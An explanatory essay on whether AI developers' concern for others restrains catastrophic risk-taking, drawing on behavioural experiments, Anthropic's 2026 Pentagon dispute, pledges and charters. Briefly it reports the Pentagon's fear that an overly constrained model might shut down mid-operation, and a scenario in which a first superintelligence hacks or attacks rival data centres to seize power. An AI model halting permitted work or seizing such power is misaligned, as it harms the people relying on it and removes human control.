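A researcher who has sold their shares may have little to lose from many AI catastrophes and still not want to hurt anyone. Not wanting to hurt anyone is an *other-regarding motive*, a reason to act that comes from concern for other people rather than from one's own gain or loss.

Concern for others is common. Every year a few hundred Americans give a kidney to a stranger. In the dictator game, one person decides how to split some money with a stranger, who can't object. In 2011 the economist Christoph Engel combined the results of over 600 versions of the game and found that people gave away 28 per cent on average, although more than a third gave nothing.

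Many people in AI say they entered the field to prevent harm, and the blogger Goedecke argues in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that they mean it. Yudkowsky was publishing papers on the danger by 2008, long before there was money in it. In February 2015, when he had no AI product to advertise, Altman said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that, as doctoral students, Amodei and Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, spent a car journey discussing which charities did the most good.

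Someone can sincerely fear a danger and still be unwilling to give up much to prevent it. People may also behave well to protect their reputations, or because a charter or law requires it, and these motives fail in different circumstances.

| Motive | If nobody would find out | If the harm is legal | If the person leaves the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for others | Still restrains | Still restrains | Leaves with them |
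| Wish for a good name | Stops restraining | Restrains if the public minds | The company still has its own name to protect |
| Duty under a charter or law | Restrains only people who follow rules anyway | Depends on the wording | Stays with the company |

### How much care would be enough?

Very little concern for each victim would be enough to restrain a developer, provided that it added up across victims. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, who gains 1 from success and loses nothing in a catastrophe, cares about each of a million strangers a hundred-thousandth as much as about themselves. Together, the strangers count as much as ten people. If each stranger would gain 0.1 from success and lose 20 in a catastrophe, the developer's total gain rises to 2 and the loss to 200, so the developer will accept a risk of no more than 1 per cent. A developer with no buffer who cared about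 nobody else would accept up to 4.8 per cent.

What developers have actually given up is better evidence of how much they care than what they have said.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic risked a lot of money to keep two limits on the US military's use of Claude. The military was already using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". It threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. Anthropic refused, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company could not "in good conscience"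 agree.

Anthropic lost its contract the next day, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), and the Pentagon applied the label in March. Anthropic's executives told the courts that they expected to lose more than $150 million a year in defence revenue immediately, and that the total damage to 2026 revenue could reach "multiple billions", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. They also said that more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and that one financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract.

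The executives were asking a court for help, so they had reason to make the damage look large, and the damage is hard to see in the company's accounts. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. At that rate, $150 million was less than two days' revenue, though a loss of $3 billion would have been about a month's.

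Refusing also made Anthropic popular. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, and Fortune (2026) reported that daily sign-ups had quadrupled since the start of the year. Amodei couldn't have counted on this, so the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will risk money to avoid harm to other people. But the company presents itself as the responsible choice, and giving in would have damaged its reputation, so it also had a self-interested reason to refuse.

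Anthropic's stand may not have protected many people. OpenAI agreed to replace Anthropic in the military's classified systems on the day Anthropic lost its contract. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775 per cent that Saturday. Altman said OpenAI's agreement respected the same two principles. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon had said publicly that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or taking humans out of targeting decisions. If both statements are true, the quarrel was mostly about who gets to decide which uses are acceptable.

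Anthropic's limits were also narrower than they sound. Amodei argued that today's AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. But he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them.

The courts have since disagreed about whether the government may punish such a refusal. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the Pentagon's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, complaining that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power"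 over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If the ruling stands, the next company with similar scruples will expect the government to penalize it for acting on them.

### The pause commitment

When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, the same month as the refusal, it dropped a promise that could have cost it much more. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to pause work on more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. Kaplan told *Time* that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while its competitors went ahead.

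This argument is reasonable, and Tan's model of a race supports it. But it applied equally well when Anthropic refused the Pentagon, which could turn to OpenAI instead. One possible explanation for the difference is how much Anthropic stood to lose, because a long pause could have pushed it out of the group of leading developers.

People find "someone else will do it" a worse excuse for some acts than for others. The economists Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found in experiments that people did not use this excuse when a social norm clearly condemned the selfish choice, but were more inclined to use it when there was no such norm. Many people think it is wrong to spy on a whole population or let a machine decide whom to kill, but far fewer think it is wrong to train a larger model.

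Some of Anthropic's critics are trying to change that. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped commitment. They counted more than 1,000 signers within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some were accelerationists, who want faster AI development, so the signers can't all have wanted Anthropic to slow down.

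Anthropic has long answered such criticism by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale as confirming that the company will slow down only if its rivals do, and thinks the document understates both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the prospectus does warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

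OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, also made a conditional offer on 30 November 2026. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, or how well a model predicts text. Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

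So far this proposal is only a promise, and OpenAI has given up nothing for it. The test will come when a company has to leave a finished model above the limit unused while its rivals catch up. Altman told *Vanity Fair* in October that if the company's share price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). That was easy to say before OpenAI had listed its shares.

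### Resigning

People who resign over safety usually give up more than people who sign statements. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within weeks he joined Anthropic, where he could continue the same work, so he probably gave up much less than Kokotajlo was prepared to lose.

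Fear of AI can also lead people to join the companies building it. Goedecke describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But he also mentions Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who joined OpenAI because he saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI very soon.

Resignations can leave a company less cautious. If 30 of its 100 researchers are worried about safety and ten of them resign, the share who are worried falls from 30 to 22 per cent, unless their departure changes somebody's mind.

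### Giving the money away

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the listing price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) takes its title from the prospectus, which makes clear that the pledges are not legally binding. The founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, so nobody can yet judge whether they will keep their pledges.

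Earlier pledges by very rich people have a poor record. Signers of the Giving Pledge, which began in 2010, promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group, counted 57 American individuals, couples or families who signed in the first year. By 2025, only one living couple among them had given away half, according to Fortune (2026). The 22 signers who had died are a fairer test, because the others still have time. Fortune (2025) reported that 8 of the 22 had fulfilled the pledge.

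Pollard reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. Anthropic has put about 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, but it still owns the fund and hasn't said when it will distribute the money. About half of the company's staff take part in a scheme for donating shares. Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they pledge, so a donation of a given size costs them less.

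Whether a pledge to donate makes a founder more careful depends on how much they value what the donations will do. A founder who gains 1 from success and loses 20 in a catastrophe will accept up to a 4.8 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they give away 80 per cent of the gain and place no value on the gifts, that limit falls to 1 per cent. If they value the gifts as much as their own spending, it stays at 4.8 per cent.

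A very generous founder might accept far more risk. The best health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, and at that price $112 billion would save about 22 million people. No charity could spend that much and still save lives at that price, but a founder who believed one could might accept a 96 per cent risk of a disaster that killed a million.

### Charters

A legal duty restrains people only if somebody can enforce it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders who own enough shares can sue over this balance, so a worker who lost a job to Claude couldn't. The duty is more useful as protection for directors who already want to put safety before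 profit, because it makes it harder for shareholders to sue them for doing so.

The OpenAI Foundation has so far given away very little of its wealth. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.025 per cent of the stake, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for a stake of this size. The comparison is harsh because the restructuring that set the size of the stake happened only in October 2025. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the Foundation has approved another $1 billion in the past eight months and paid out several hundred million. The grants may do a lot of good, but they don't make OpenAI's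 models safer to release unless they fund safety work.

### When does concern for others weaken?

People are kinder when they can't avoid knowing whom they hurt. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, students could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and give the stranger $5. Fourteen of 19 chose the equal split.

For another group, the researchers hid what the stranger would get. These students knew that one option paid them $6 and the other $5, but the $6 option was equally likely to hurt or help the stranger. They could find out which by clicking a button for free, and 14 of 32 didn't click. Where the hidden payments matched the original game, only 6 of 16 chose the equal split. These groups were small, but in 2023 Linh Vu and colleagues combined 22 studies with more than 6,500 participants and found that about 40 per cent avoided such information.

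An AI company could likewise avoid learning about a danger by not testing for it. The leading companies do test their models, and they publish many unflattering results. But California is now using OpenAI's disclosures against it in court, which gives every developer a reason to test less thoroughly.

Competition might weaken people's scruples too. In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered students in Bonn €10 to let the researchers kill a laboratory mouse that would otherwise live. When students decided alone, 46 per cent took the money. Other students bargained in pairs over how to split €20, which they received only if they agreed to let the seller's mouse be killed. Of these sellers, 72 per cent were willing to accept €10 or less. The share was 76 per cent in a larger market with several buyers and sellers.

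Bartling, Özdemir and Ernst Fehr reported in 2023 that repeated choices, not markets, caused the erosion of moral values that Falk and Szech had attributed to markets. Falk and Szech's traders had ten rounds in which to make a deal, while the students deciding alone chose only once. This isn't very reassuring about AI companies, which every few months decide whether to release a new model. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of giving in each time has a 65 per cent chance of giving in at least once in ten decisions.

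In an experiment published in 2020, Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber put students in groups of eight and killed eight mice if even one member took the money. About 59 per cent took it, compared with 46 per cent of students deciding alone. If each of the other seven has a 46 per cent chance of taking the money, all seven will refuse only 1.3 per cent of the time. A student who refuses will therefore almost certainly give up €10 without saving any mice. An engineer is in a similar position if they think colleagues or rival companies will build a dangerous model anyway.

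Students in a laboratory differ from company leaders in ways that could make these effects stronger or weaker. Leaders have billions of dollars at stake instead of €10, and their teams can keep unpleasant facts from them. But leaders also have months to think, they face journalists and courts, and some chose this work because they were worried about AI. The experiments are better evidence of what weakens concern for others than of how much it would weaken among company leaders.

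### Good intentions can justify taking risks

Strong concern for others doesn't always make people cautious. Goedecke explains that a researcher who expects somebody to build superintelligence may feel obliged to build a safe one first. Some also believe that the first superintelligence will stop everyone else's AI research by hacking or even attacking rival data centres. Someone who trusts only their own company could therefore consider it a duty to seize that power, as the project head does in Forethought's scenario.

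This reasoning can go wrong even if the researcher's company really is safer. Suppose a rival working alone would take its time and run a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the researcher's company joins in, both have to hurry, and the risk becomes 20 per cent if the rival finishes first and 12 per cent if the researcher's company does. If each is equally likely to finish first, joining has raised the overall risk from 10 to 16 per cent, though the researcher may still feel justified because 12 is less than 20.

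Optimism about AI's benefits has a similar effect. The developer who cared slightly about a million strangers accepted a risk of up to 1 per cent when success would bring each stranger 0.1. If the developer thinks success would bring each of them 2, perhaps by curing diseases, the limit rises to 9.5 per cent, nearly twice what the selfish developer with no buffer would accept.

### Which victims get noticed?

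Concern for others restrained that developer only because it grew with the number of victims, up to a million people, and in practice it often doesn't. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If the developer cared no more about a million victims than about a thousand, they would accept a risk of up to 83 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

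People may also care more about a victim they can picture. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people gave an average of $2.38 out of $5 after reading about a hungry girl called Rokia, and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. The effect is in doubt because Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and found no difference.

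Developers' concern for others, if it is real, would do most to protect people they can easily imagine, such as the victims of a pandemic or a faked sexual image. It would do much less for a graduate whom nobody hired or a voter whose influence slowly faded. Developers haven't ignored those people completely. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, according to Canelakes. That is about $1,650 for each American job cut that employers attributed to AI in the first ten months of 2026, though many of those cuts probably had nothing to do with Claude.
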